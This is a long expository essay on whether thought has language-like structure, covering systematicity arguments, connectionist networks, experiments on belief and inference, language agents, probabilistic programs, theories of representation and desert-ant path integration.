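Ten names and five verbs give 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 thoughts of the form "Louise called Abdel" (counting those that repeat a name, such as "Louise called Louise"). Adding "believes that" allows any of the ten names to go in front of any of the 500 thoughts, as in "Maria believes that Louise called Abdel", which gives 5,000 more. Doing the same to those gives another 50,000, and so on without end.

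Premise 1 is the weak one, because nobody lives long enough to think more than a limited number of thoughts. Fodor's defence, taken from Noam Chomsky's work on language, was that memory and lifespan limit what people do but not their underlying ability. The encyclopedia supports this with the question of how many kilograms of fresh citrus reach Antarctic research stations each year, which most readers have never considered but can understand at once. A sceptic can reply that a limited creature needs only a limited ability. But the realist can make nearly as strong a case from a more modest premise. The sixteen pieces in the example give 55,500 thoughts, and it would be strange if the brain had a separate, unrelated state for each.

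The argument from systematicity avoids infinity altogether.

1. Anyone who can think that Louise called Abdel can also think that Abdel called Louise, and the same goes for almost any relation.
2. If thoughts have reusable parts, this is what we should expect, since both thoughts use the same parts.
3. If thoughts have no parts, the two abilities are separate, and it is a coincidence that people have both.
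4. So thoughts probably have reusable parts.

The evidence for premise 1 comes mostly from what people say and from introspection, so it doesn't cover babies or animals. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a version of the premise for babies and animals, in which any creature that can learn one arrangement can also learn the reverse.

Even if the argument works, it does not show that the parts form sentences, since maps also have reusable parts. *The Best Game in Town*, a 2023 defence of the hypothesis by Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, accepts this point, credits it to the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, and relies mainly on other evidence.

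### Networks without symbols

Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, deny premise 3 of the systematicity argument. They say there can be a good reason why a network has both abilities even if it has no symbol for Louise. Paul Smolensky published a method for this in 1990, and a toy version needs only addition and subtraction.

Suppose a network represents Louise by the pair of numbers (1, 2) and Abdel by (3, 1). To record who called whom, it stores the sum of their pairs, followed by the caller's pair minus the other person's. "Louise called Abdel" becomes (4, 3) and (−2, 1), while "Abdel called Louise" becomes (4, 3) and (2, −1).

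Louise's pair does not appear in either record, but the network can find the caller by adding the two stored pairs and halving the result. For "Louise called Abdel", the sum is (2, 4), and half of that is (1, 2), Louise's pair. To find the person called, the network subtracts the second stored pair from the first and halves the result, which gives (3, 1), Abdel's pair. The method works for any two people in either role, so a network that uses it will be systematic.

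Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that if a network behaves systematically, it may be implementing a language of thought, just as circuits implement a program. Realists can add that being a network doesn't make a system systematic, since someone could train one to handle "Louise called Abdel" but fail on "Abdel called Louise". They are right, but someone could also write a symbolic program in which "Louise" can only fill the caller's place. Both sides need a further assumption to explain why real thinkers don't have such gaps.

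For language models, the further assumption can come from training. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, say that the models are hardly systematic before training and become systematic through exposure to language. This might happen because the same names turn up in both roles throughout ordinary text, and a model that treated the two uses as unrelated would make worse predictions.

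Lupyan and his co-authors suspect that language does something similar for people. People without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even in a society that counts. If public language gives human thought much of its structure, systematic talk is poor evidence for a separate inner language. Realists therefore need evidence from tasks that depend as little as possible on speech, such as tracking a moving object.

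### Six marks of an inner language

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues look for evidence of this kind. They list six properties they expect to find together in a language of thought, but allow that a system might lack some and still qualify. Many of their examples concern "object files", the visual system's temporary records of things it is tracking.

1. **Discrete constituents.** We can delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and leave "pink" untouched. In a picture of a pink square, the same patch shows both the colour and the shape. It would count against separate parts in visual memory if people who forgot an object's colour always forgot its other features too. In experiments they forget colour and orientation independently, and they can forget whether a book was open while remembering its colour.

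2. **Role-filler independence.** Louise is the same Louise whether she calls or answers, and the role of caller is the same whoever fills it. It would count against this if people could recognise a relation only between the things they had first seen in it. But people searching for a picture of a cup containing a phone tend to be fooled by a pan containing an egg, and not by a book on a table.

3. **Predicate-argument structure.** "That ball is red" applies a predicate to a subject and is true or false, whereas a bare list of labels such as "ball, red" isn't. If people lost track of an object whenever one of its recorded features changed, the record might be only a description for finding the object. In fact people often record an object's colour and still follow the object when its colour changes, so the colour seems to be something the record attributes to the object.

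4. **Logical operators.** These are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if". It would count against them if people handled negation in some other way, for example by picturing an empty park to think that there is no rabbit in the park. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues know of no study of whether object files contain such symbols, and their evidence for operators comes from reasoning.

5. **Inferential promiscuity.** Thoughts are available as premises for automatic inference, without any need for deliberate reasoning in words. It would count against this if the logical form of an argument affected people only when they were trying to be logical.

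6. **Abstract content.** A symbol can stand for bottles in general without representing any particular shape or colour. It would count against this if seeing a picture of an apple helped people only with similar pictures. In one experiment it also helped them to identify the word "apple" when the word appeared on the same moving object. The benefit did not extend to words that are merely associated, such as "bread" and "butter".

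The main prediction is that these properties cluster, so that finding one makes the others more likely. Some of the clustering is weaker evidence than it looks, because Quilty-Dunn and colleagues define the third property so that it requires the first two, and the fourth so that it requires the second. Abstract content and automatic inference are more independent of the rest, so finding them in the same system is more informative. The individual results are also quite strong. For example, a theory on which visual memory contains only picture-like records has trouble explaining how people can forget colour and orientation separately.

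### Experiments on belief and inference

The evidence about vision concerns records that last a few seconds. For evidence about beliefs, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum begin with a card-sorting experiment that Jerome Bruner and colleagues published in 1956. Some people had to make a pile of the spades and clubs, and others a pile of the cards that were not diamonds and not hearts. In an ordinary deck these are the same 26 cards, but people with the negative instruction were slower and made more mistakes.

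According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, the two groups' beliefs about their task differ in inner structure. Someone with the positive rule sees a spade, recognizes it as one and finds a match. Someone with the negative rule sees the same card but then has to work out that a spade is neither a diamond nor a heart. They argue that a dispositionalist can't explain this difference, because a disposition to sort the black cards and a disposition to sort the cards that aren't red seem to be the same disposition.

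Dispositionalists can reply that the two groups differ in their dispositions as well as in speed. If the experimenter slipped in a joker, only people following the negative rule would put it in the pile. This is a good answer to the claim that dispositionalists cannot tell the beliefs apart, but it does not explain why people are slower with the negative rule. Structure does explain this, although the structure might belong to the English instruction that people repeat to themselves rather than to a separate language of thought.

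The second experiment makes inner speech a less likely explanation. Carlo Reverberi and colleagues (2012) gave people a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" and then showed them a 3 so briefly that they were not aware of seeing it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum report that people then responded faster to an 8, but that an unseen 8 did not speed up their response to a 3. This pattern matches logical entailment, since "8" follows from "if 3 then 8" and "3", but nothing about 3 follows from "if 3 then 8" and "8".

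A mere association between the two numbers could produce a benefit in only one direction, because associations can have a direction and "3" comes before "8" in the sentence. Testing "There is an 8 if there is a 3" is a good way to separate the two explanations, since it means the same thing but reverses the order of the numbers. If an unseen 3 still helps with 8, word order cannot be the reason.

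Benedek Kurdi and Yarrow Dunham (2021) tested logic against association more directly. Participants read that if they saw a green circle they could conclude that someone called Ibbonif was trustworthy, and if they saw a purple pentagon they could conclude that he was malicious. They then saw one of the shapes. Since everyone had read his name with one good word and one bad word, association alone should have left them neutral. As Quilty-Dunn and colleagues report, participants' quick, unreflective reactions to Ibbonif depended on which shape they had seen. People who accepted a common fallacy about "if" when asked directly also committed it in these quick reactions, and people who rejected it did not. In other work, telling people once about a pairing between a group and pleasant or unpleasant pictures changed such reactions more than showing them 37 actual pairings did.

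People also seem to notice whether a conclusion follows from its premises, even when noticing this interferes with their task. They are slower to judge that "penguins fly" is false when it follows from "all birds fly" and "penguins are birds" than when it doesn't follow. This happens even if the experimenter tells them to ignore the argument and judge only the conclusion, and even while a second task occupies their memory.

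Steven Piantadosi and colleagues (2016) studied how people learn concepts with a logical structure by teaching participants invented words. A "wudsy", for example, was the tallest object that was either blue or green. They compared people's learning with several computer models. Models that judged by similarity to known examples fitted the human results badly. Models that had to build all other logical operators from a single one fitted better, and models with built-in versions of "and", "or", "not" and "if" fitted better still. Adding equivalents of words like "all" and "some" improved the fit again. These results support the view that the mind has a rich set of logical operators, but only relative to the other models compared.

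Together, these studies are hard to explain by association alone. They are weaker evidence against the view that public language supplies the structure, because the subjects were mostly adults who read English sentences or learned new words. The work on object files is better evidence against that view, since some of its effects remain when people repeat words aloud to block inner speech. But it mostly concerns the first three properties and the last, and the evidence for inner logic relies much more on sentences.

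### One person under two names

Realists have another argument for inner structure, which does not rely on experiments. Anna has read *Middlemarch* and believes that George Eliot was a great novelist. She has heard of a translator called Mary Ann Evans, and does not believe that Evans was a great novelist. George Eliot was Evans's pen name. If Anna's belief were only a relation between her, a certain woman and the property of being a great novelist, she would both have it and lack it. Philosophers call belief reports "opaque" because replacing one name with another for the same person can make a true report false.

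On the realist's account, Anna has two representations of one woman, one under the name Eliot and one under the name Evans, and doesn't know that they refer to the same person. A dispositionalist can point out that Anna is disposed to say yes to "Was Eliot a great novelist?" and no to the same question about Evans. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that this difference in behaviour is what needs explaining. They report that Schwitzgebel treats such people as partway between believing and not believing, which fits his general view but doesn't explain why the two names make a difference.

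Realism also better explains what happens when Anna learns that Eliot was Evans. Everything she knew about the novelist immediately becomes available when she thinks about the translator, and vice versa. This is easy to understand if she had two reusable parts and has now linked them. It would be much odder if a hundred separate states all happened to change together.

Two linked records need not be sentences, though. A library catalogue could have one card for Eliot and another for Evans, joined with a paper clip. Opacity supports separate, reusable representations but leaves their format open. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's own account, Anna's two representations also have the same content, so they are distinguished by their vehicles.

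### Structured representation and structured computation

In *The computational and the representational language-of-thought hypotheses*, Chalmers (2023) distinguishes two hypotheses that go by the same name. The representational hypothesis is that thoughts involve sentence-like structures. For example, a representation of Biden combines with a representation of being president, and both can recur in other thoughts. The computational hypothesis adds that thinking consists of operations on those same parts, so the smallest meaningful units are also the smallest units of computation. Chalmers finds the first hypothesis plausible and rejects the second.

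The toy network's records represent a caller and a person called, and both people can appear in either role. But the network adds and subtracts single numbers, and no single number stands for anyone. It can also turn "Louise called Abdel" into "Abdel called Louise" in a way that the classical picture leaves out, by reversing the signs of the last two numbers, from (−2, 1) to (2, −1), without having to find the two people and swap them.

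Chalmers uses such operations to argue against the claim that networks merely implement a language of thought. To implement an algorithm, he says, a system must carry out a more detailed version of the same steps. Symbolic steps, such as taking a thought apart and recombining the pieces, are only a small fraction of what a network can do with its patterns, and he thinks the other operations account for most of its success.

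He concludes that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues have defended only the representational hypothesis, and his only objection to that hypothesis is its "relative unambition". None of their six properties requires the meaningful parts to be the units of computation as well. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues do have some evidence about process, and not only about what people can represent. In studies of geometrical shapes, the length of a shape's description in a proposed inner language predicted how long people took to memorise the shape and later recognise it. But a network could also need longer for complicated shapes, so the timing does not settle which kind of computation the brain uses.

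Chalmers's distinction also exposes a gap in the six properties. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues hold that networks like Smolensky's lack role-filler independence because they do not preserve the original parts inside the combination, but Chalmers still counts them as having structured representations. The disagreement is partly about whether a part has to be present in the record or only recoverable from it. Recoverability seems to be enough to explain why people can think both thoughts about Louise and Abdel.

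### Whether structure is part of what belief is

A deflationist about belief such as Schwitzgebel can accept the results of every experiment described here and say that they reveal how humans manage to believe things. Studies of human believers cannot show that a creature without structured mental content would lack beliefs.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that scientists find out what something is by finding what explains its behaviour. They mention an imaginary planet with animals that look and act like cats but have different DNA. These animals are cats on a superficial view but not on a deep one. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum want a deep view of belief, so they think that if structured representations explain why beliefs combine in inference and why people can believe something under one name but not another, beliefs are relations to such representations.

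The reply is reasonable, but we can compare belief with clocks instead of cats. Horologists who had seen only clocks with springs would be wrong to conclude that every clock must have one, since some use quartz crystals. Similarly, if psychologists discovered that one person in ten reasons with inner maps and diagrams and has no inner sentences, it would be bizarre to conclude that these people had never believed anything. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do not have to draw that conclusion, since they grant that a realist can reject the language-like format. But once realists allow other formats, belief does not require sentence-like structure, even if that structure is how humans meet the requirements for belief.

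Egan can accept even more of the evidence, since she leaves it to scientists to discover how inner vehicles are structured. An inner grammar would determine how the meaning of a whole thought depends on the meanings of its parts, but not what the parts mean. In the toy network, (1, 2) stands for Louise only by stipulation. So evidence for structured content is not yet evidence for strong content, though it rules out any deflationism that treats the structure as merely a feature of our descriptions.

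### Agents that keep notes in English

In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini claim that some AI systems already satisfy Fodor's hypothesis, and that "their language of thought is English". Their main example of these systems, which are called language agents, is a set of characters that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each character has a file, called its memory stream, that records its observations in English. A language model scores the entries for importance, picks out relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One character, who began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do there.

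Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini test the agents against three conditions that Fodor gave in 1987. Beliefs must be able to be true or false, and desires to be satisfied or not. Both must have causal powers. The everyday generalisations about them, such as that people do what they think will get them what they want, must also be largely true. An English sentence can be true or false, the sentences in the file affect what the character does, and one can predict its behaviour by reading them.

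But none of the three conditions involves grammar, which the language of thought hypothesis adds to the rest of Fodor's view. The sentences in the file have a grammar, but so does the sentence "the library closes at six" in Maria's diary, and a diary does not think. Fodor's hypothesis also requires the process of thinking to respond to the structure of the sentences. In Smallville, that process takes place in the language model, which turns each sentence into long lists of numbers before processing it. Whether the agent thinks in English therefore depends on what happens inside the model.

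The file also differs from Fodor's account in how it represents belief and desire. For Fodor, believing that there will be a party and wanting a party involve the same inner sentence in different roles. According to *AI Wellbeing*, the best candidate for a character's desire is an entry that begins "You desire that" and then states what the character wants. This entry is stored in the same file as the character's observations, and taken literally it is a belief about what the character desires. The paper's defenders can say that the model treats such entries as goals, which gives them the role of desires. They may be right, but then the difference between belief and desire again depends on the model, not the file.

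The file also omits much of what such an agent takes for granted. A character that invites people to a party acts as though guests need to know the time, but the file needs no entry for this because the language model supplies it. If the agent believes this, the belief is in the model's weights, in whatever form they carry it. The English sentences in the file look more like notes the agent works from than the medium of its thought.

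A researcher could test how much the grammar of the notes matters by changing "Klaus owes Maria money" to "Maria owes Klaus money" and seeing whether the agent's plans reverse. The test would have to cover many relations, unfamiliar names and negated sentences. An agent that passed would be using the structure of its notes, and in that respect Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's claim would be largely right. An agent that often confused lender and borrower would be storing English sentences without thinking in English. The Smallville characters ran on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so we could learn little about newer agents from their mistakes.

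### Roles and fillers inside a model

A language model that reads "Louise called Abdel, who was asleep" has to keep track of who was asleep. Cognitive scientists use the term variable binding for temporarily attaching a value, here Abdel, to a role such as "the one who was asleep". Quilty-Dunn and colleagues regard it as a classic case of symbolic computation. They cite early attempts to build variable binding into neural networks, along with papers that question those attempts, but make no claim about what networks could never do.

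Their negative evidence about AI is now dated. For instance, they reported a 2022 test in which the image generator DALL-E 2 could not reliably distinguish "a spoon in a cup" from "a cup on a spoon". That system had trouble tracking which object filled which role, but its failure is very weak evidence about a language model of 2026. A year after the test, Chalmers already thought it arguable that large language models combined structured representations with computation below the level of symbols. He noted that a model starts with a separate vector for each word, so "Biden is president" begins as a sequence of discrete parts, although the individual numbers in a vector usually have no clear meaning.

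Attention mixes information between words at every layer, so parts that enter the network as separate vectors may not stay separate. A probe that could read off who called whom would not be enough evidence either, since the network might not use the information that the probe finds. An intervention would be more convincing. Suppose researchers found whatever marks Louise as the caller and Abdel as the person called, and exchanged only those two marks. If the model then answered every question as though Abdel had made the call, and the same exchange worked for other names and verbs, its roles and fillers would be independent. The 2025 work that traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's use of separately stored facts is some evidence of reusable parts, but combining two facts is easier than keeping track of who did what to whom.

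A successful exchange would support only Chalmers's representational hypothesis. The toy network has no symbols for its computation to work on, yet it would pass a version of the same test, because reversing the signs of its second pair makes Abdel the caller.

### Programs as a medium of thought

In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, argues that human thinking rests on models of the world that children have before they learn language and that animals have too. He proposes building these models into AI systems as probabilistic programs, which are computer code that describes how a situation might have come about, including the parts that depend on chance. The computer can then reason backwards from what happened to what probably caused it. In Tenenbaum's design, a language model translates English into such a program, and a separate procedure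 does the reasoning.

In one of his examples, a person reads that Val and Gale lost a canoe race to Sam and Kay, and has to judge how strong Sam is. The language model turns the report into a line of code that records the teams and the loser, and writes a small program about how strength and effort affect a race.

In a simplified calculation, each athlete is equally likely to be strong or weak, the team with more strong members wins, and a coin toss decides ties. Before the race, the probability that Sam is strong is 50%. His team wins 11 times in 16 if he is strong and 5 times in 16 if he is weak, so after a win the probability that he is strong rises to 11/16, or about 69%. If we then learn that Kay had barely slept and so counts as weak, a strong Sam would win half the time and a weak Sam one time in eight. Given the win, the probability that Sam is strong rises to 80%.

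The program draws this second conclusion because Sam and Kay are separate parts of it, and a new fact about one changes what the result implies about the other. When Tenenbaum's colleagues added surprising facts like a stomach virus or an energy drink, their prototype came much closer to people's judgements than a language model reasoning in English did. In another experiment, a language model turned descriptions of stacked red and yellow blocks into simulations, which predicted people's guesses about which blocks would fall if someone bumped the table.

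Tenenbaum calls this work preliminary. In the areas where the programs predict human reasoning best, scientists wrote at least part of the code themselves, and he leaves open whether the brain works this way. He also argues from the uneven performance of language models. GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025 that OpenAI has since replaced, got a perfect score on a hard competition for high school students but less than 75% on one for third and fourth graders. This surprising gap is weak evidence that the model had no structured representations, because a network might have the right structure and sometimes fail to use it. Fodor's defenders similarly explain many human errors by limits on memory and attention.

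Lupyan and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from language models. They think words contain abstractions that earlier generations worked out, and that a powerful enough learner acquires much of the structure of the world by learning to predict text. Tenenbaum can point to evidence that the brain's language areas are not active when people do arithmetic or think about what others believe. Lupyan and colleagues reply that language may shape these abilities as they develop, even if the mature brain handles them elsewhere. They note that deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have difficulty with tasks about other people's minds. Both views could be partly right. Babies may start with some structured representations and acquire many more from language, while a language model gets whatever structure it has from text.

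Tenenbaum's hybrid comes closer to Fodor's hypothesis than the Smallville characters do, because its reasoning procedure operates on the parts of the program. It is less clear what the parts are about. The code names the athletes "sam" and "kay", but the procedure would run the same way if someone renamed them after companies that submit joint bids for contracts.

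## Inner states that guide behaviour

Since the labels in Tenenbaum's program do not settle what its parts are about, many philosophers look instead at what a system does with its inner states. Guidance is the use of an inner state to steer behaviour, as when Maria leaves the house by five because she remembers the closing time. But many things steer behaviour without seeming to represent anything, so a theory of guidance has to explain what distinguishes representations from the rest.

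### Firing pins and frogs

In his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey argues that anyone who calls a state a representation should be able to explain how it functions as one. He calls this the "job description challenge". He objects to calling a brain cell a representation just because it reliably fires when a certain thing is present. He calls such cells receptors and compares them to the firing pin in a gun, which sets off the cartridge when someone pulls the trigger but doesn't represent the trigger being pulled.

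Gładziejewski, in *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*, reviews several attempts to meet the challenge. If a state represents whatever it reliably goes along with, almost everything is a representation, because reliable connections are everywhere. Following Dretske, we can also require that the connection make the state useful to some larger system. The firing pin meets this requirement, because its usefulness depends on its moving when someone pulls the trigger, but it doesn't represent the trigger being pulled. We can then require that the state be useful because of the information it carries. Ramsey replies that this goes beyond a reliable connection only if somebody works out what the state indicates, as a driver does with a fuel gauge. Nobody inside a toad's head reads its cells, and if somebody did, we would have to explain how that reader understood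 them.

Ramsey accepts that receptors matter, but he thinks they work like gear wheels, which pass an effect along, and that calling them representations adds nothing to the explanation.

Michael Anderson and Gregg Rosenberg's guidance theory explains what a state represents by how it is used rather than by what causes it. A state represents flies for a frog if the frog standardly uses states of that type to guide its actions with respect to flies. For an action to be "with respect to" flies, an observer must be able to make rational sense of it, and the frog must behave as if it assumed that the state carried information about flies. The fly must also be what the frog is trying to affect and keeps track of as it acts. The theory doesn't count a gun's firing pin as a representation, because a gun does not act for reasons.

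Anderson and Rosenberg contrast the frog with a slime mould that moves in response to light, which they regard as a purely causal process. They argue that the frog's response can fail to match the stimulus in two ways. Bits of paper and dots on a screen activate the same cells as flies do. And if a surgeon removes one side of the optic tectum, the part of the brain that contains these cells, nerve fibres from the eye can grow into the other side, and the frog then snaps at the mirror image of the fly's position.

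Gładziejewski thinks neither fact requires representation. Flies, dots and bits of paper are all small, dark and moving, and the cells respond to those properties. The rewired frog is like a light switch connected to the wrong lamp. A reflex would explain everything the frog does, including its failures, so he concludes that its cells are only receptors that guide action.

He is right that a response can fail to match its stimulus without any representation being involved. But the light switch is a poor match for the frog. A miswired switch turns on the wrong lamp, whereas the place where the frog wrongly snaps depends on where the fly is. This suggests that the frog has an orderly arrangement of states, one for each direction, which the operation has reversed. The frog's cells may be mere receptors for flies and still do more than that for directions.

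### What a map adds

Gładziejewski's positive proposal begins with three people who have to cross an unfamiliar city. One follows a local who knows the way, one follows a trail of little red balls, and one uses a map. All three are guided, but he thinks only the map directly guides its user by representing the city. The balls do not stand in for the route, because they are lying on it.

The map works because its layout matches that of the streets. If the printer had put the bridge too far north, the traveller would go wrong in a way predictable from the map. Gładziejewski therefore requires that a representation guide action, and that the success of this guidance depend non-accidentally on how well the representation's structure corresponds to that of what it represents. Neither guidance nor structural correspondence is enough alone. A map of one town may also match another town where nobody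 ever uses it, and the red balls guide someone without representing anything.

Anderson later made part of this concession himself, accepting in a 2009 article with Anthony Chemero that not everything that guides action is a representation. Gładziejewski points out that the guidance theory therefore needs a further condition. Structure is a good candidate, because it gives the state a function that a gear wheel lacks. The desert ant is a much better test of this condition than the frog, because biologists can compare changes in the ant's navigational record with what happens to the ant.

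### How an ant finds its way home

A desert ant keeps track of its nest by path integration. In principle, it could do this by adding up its movements as vectors, each with an eastward and a northward part. The distances in this invented trip are in metres.

| Movement | Change (east, north) | Position relative to the nest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m east | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| 4 m north | (0, 4) | (5, 4) |
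| 2 m west | (−2, 0) | (3, 4) |

The ant finds food at (3, 4). To get home, it must reverse both signs and travel (−3, −4), which is 3 m west and 4 m south. By Pythagoras's theorem, the straight line home is √(3² + 4²) = 5 m, although the ant walked 11 m on the way out.

Real ants get their directions mainly from the pattern of light in the sky, and they estimate distance largely from their own strides. They do not add vectors exactly. *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis fortis* (Müller and Wehner, 1988) reports small, systematic errors in experiments that controlled the ants' routes to food, and concludes that the ants use a simpler calculation that comes close to the right answer.

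Suppose an experimenter moves the ant in the example from (3, 4) to (103, 4), 100 m to the east. If it still travels (−3, −4), it will end up at (100, 0), 100 m east of its nest. Bollig, Freire and colleagues (2026) report this behaviour in *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants*. They set up a feeder 10 m from a nest in Tunisia, caught ants at it and released them about 100 m away. Each ant received a crumb of food and immediately ran the 10 m that would have taken it home from the feeder. Ants that finish such a run without finding the nest search in widening loops, returning repeatedly to the place where the nest should have been.

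In another version of the experiment, experimenters carry ants from the food directly to their own nest entrance, but the ants do not go in. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) reports that they hurry away from the nest in the direction that would have led home from the feeder, despite the smell of the nest and the nestmates rushing in and out. The record returns to zero only once the ant is inside the nest.

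### Ants on stilts

If ants measure distance by their strides, changing the length of their legs should make them misjudge it. Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006), in *The Ant Odometer*, tested this by lengthening some ants' legs and shortening others'. An ant with a 1 cm stride needs 500 strides to get home from 5 m away. If longer legs then increase its stride to 1.5 cm, those 500 strides will carry it 7.5 m.

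The team published a detailed analysis the following year. The ants had learned to walk along a 10 m channel from the nest to a feeder. At the feeder, the researchers glued pig bristles to some ants' legs as stilts and cut other ants' legs down to stumps. Each group had 25 ants. The researchers then put each ant in a longer channel and recorded where it began to search for the nest. Afterwards they returned the ants to the nest and tested them again once they had walked to the feeder on their altered legs.

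| Legs | Search distance just after the change | Search distance after walking out on the same legs |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Normal | 10.20 m | – |
| Feet removed | 6.95 m | 9.55 m |
| Legs cut halfway up the shin | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

The last column shows that the ants could walk the right distance on stilts or stumps. They misjudged it only when their leg length changed between the outward trip and the return.

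Strides may not account for the whole effect. High-speed film of other ants suggested that stilts should have increased the distance by about 32%, whereas the actual increase was 50%. Ants on stumps also fell further short than their strides predicted. The researchers thought the ants might also use the sight of the ground moving past, though earlier work had found that this makes only a small difference.

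### False or merely out of place

For a realist, the displaced ant has a false representation of where its nest is. Its inner state represents the nest as 10 m away in a certain direction. That was true at the feeder and became false when the experimenter moved the ant, although its navigational record had not changed. The content of the state explains why the ant runs in a straight line, stops where it does, and searches there for the nest.

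A deflationist about content can explain the same run without calling any state false. The ant's brain combines signals from its compass and its legs into a running total, and on the return trip the ant walks until the total reaches zero. Ants normally travel on foot, so the total nearly always reaches zero at the nest. After the ant has been moved in a plastic tube, the computation runs as usual but no longer brings the ant home. Similarly, the edge-finding filter described earlier does its usual calculation when a shadow sets it off. For Egan, "the ant misrepresents where its nest is" would be a useful gloss on this causal explanation.

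Both explanations predict the result of the displacement experiment, so it favours neither. An experiment on shortcuts better tests how much the ant's inner states can do. Voegeli and colleagues trained ants to visit two feeders in separate channels, with A 4.5 m from the nest and B 5.7 m from it. The channels were 45° apart, which put the feeders 4.1 m from each other. The ants had never walked directly between them. In the test, an ant found A gone and entered a new channel along the line between A and B.

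Of 60 ants, 40 went towards B before making their first U-turn. Among 17 ants that knew only A, 8 went left and 9 went right. The channel walls also hid part of the sky, which distorts an ant's compass by an amount that depends on the time of day. The researchers used earlier measurements of this distortion to predict where the ants would take B to be. The ants' searches peaked closer to the predicted positions than to B's real position.

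Realists can use this result to support their view. The researchers used where the ants took the food to be to predict where they would search, just as we use the content of a person's belief to predict their mistakes. The result also rules out a very simple deflationist account in which the ant has only a counter that drives it home. But a deflationist can make the same prediction by adding the stored vectors and the distorted compass to the computation. We could not tell from the ants' behaviour whether "B is over there" describes a further fact about the ant or summarises the facts about its vectors, compass and computation.

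The stilts raise a problem for realists too, because the ant's record could be about distance or about strides. An ant on stilts is wrong by half about the distance home but much less wrong about the number of strides. The researchers estimate that it took 1,066 strides before searching, compared with 924 for a normal ant. A realist who uses Shea's rule for fixing content can answer that distance explains why ants get home, and that strides help only because they measure it. Even if that is right, the ant gives us less reason to think the record has a single determinate content than the phrase "where home is" suggests.

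The ant meets Gładziejewski's two conditions, whichever of these contents we choose. Its vectors guide it, and they guide it successfully because differences between them match differences between places. This is a good reason to treat them as more than receptors.

### Learning from mistakes

Some realists think the strongest evidence for representation comes from what a creature does after a failure. Fodor argued that he and Macbeth sometimes make mistakes about daggers but can find out and recover, whereas a frog cannot tell that the pellet it snapped at was not a fly.

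In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski argue for realism from such mistakes. In their example, Alice waits at a stop for the 9:05 bus to her university. The stop has no timetable, and she does not know that the company cancelled the service the day before.

1. Alice is instrumentally rational, which means that she chooses suitable means to her goals.
2. If she is instrumentally rational and represents her situation well enough, she will choose means that are likely to work.
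3. Waiting at this stop is not likely to work.
4. So either she is not instrumentally rational or she does not represent her situation well enough.
5. She is instrumentally rational, so she does not represent her situation well enough.

The argument is valid, but it shows only that a creature fails to represent its situation well enough, which is also true of a creature with no representations. To misrepresent a situation, a creature must represent it. It is easy to argue that Alice does. She is sitting on the bench because she expects a bus, and it is hard to explain her behaviour without mentioning this. The two sides dispute whether the ant has any representation that could be wrong. A deflationist about belief can also accept that Alice has a false belief and treat that belief as a pattern in her dispositions.

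Bielecka and Miłkowski know that the argument about Alice does not cover the mechanisms in her head, so they add an argument about learning. A creature that learns from its mistakes gets better at achieving its goals. They explain the improvement by saying that its representations have become more accurate, which requires that the earlier ones were less accurate. They draw on control theory, particularly a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that every optimal controller has a model of what it controls. If circumstances change, a good controller has to detect that its model is inaccurate and revise it.

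Gładziejewski gives a reason to doubt that learning always works like this. He describes Randall Beer's 2003 study of a simulated creature, controlled by a small neural network, that moved from side to side to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Beer found no state in the network that occurred for only one of the two shapes, and concluded that the network had no representations. Gładziejewski then imagines a robot with a similar network that receives a signal whenever an action fails and uses it to adjust its connections. The robot learns from its mistakes, but they seem to be practical mistakes, and nothing in it has become more accurate. We could call the failure a detected misrepresentation only if we already knew that a representation had guided the action.

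This is a good objection to the claim that all learning from mistakes involves misrepresentation. It is less effective against a narrower claim that Bielecka and Miłkowski also make. They allow that a system can adjust itself through simple feedback without being sensitive to what its model represents, and they look for that sensitivity in systems that check a model against several sources of information. If two signals disagree, such a system can treat one of them as wrong. A deflationist can call this a comparison between signals, but still has to explain why the signals ought to agree. They ought to agree because both normally depend on the same fact about the world.

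Ants do little checking of this kind. The ones that ran away from their own nest ignored excellent evidence of where they were. Voegeli and colleagues describe another series of experiments, in which researchers repeatedly moved ants from a feeder to a nearby release point, so that the home vector was wrong every time. Even after dozens of trips, the ants never learned to run straight home. They shifted the home vector by some angle, and the vector they used to find the food on their next trip shifted by the same angle. That looks more like a single setting changing in response to failure than an ant working out what went wrong.

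Bollig and colleagues report behaviour closer to checking. When an ant had reached the supposed position of its nest, they put it in a small arena with four ants from a hostile colony. It then searched more widely than ants that had been alone, whereas meeting four nestmates made no significant difference. The researchers think the strangers made the ant less certain where it was. However, ants that met strangers also walked faster throughout the 15-minute search, and faster ants tended to search more widely, so agitation may account for some of the effect.

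### Reading a network's activations

Researchers can record and alter a language model's inner states much more easily than an ant's. They often read these states with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations.

A researcher who wants to know whether a model distinguishes true sentences from false ones might collect sentences already known to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". She gives them to the model one at a time and records the activations at a chosen layer for the last token of each sentence. She labels each recording "true" or "false" and trains a probe to predict the labels from the recordings alone. She then tests the probe on recordings she left out of the training.

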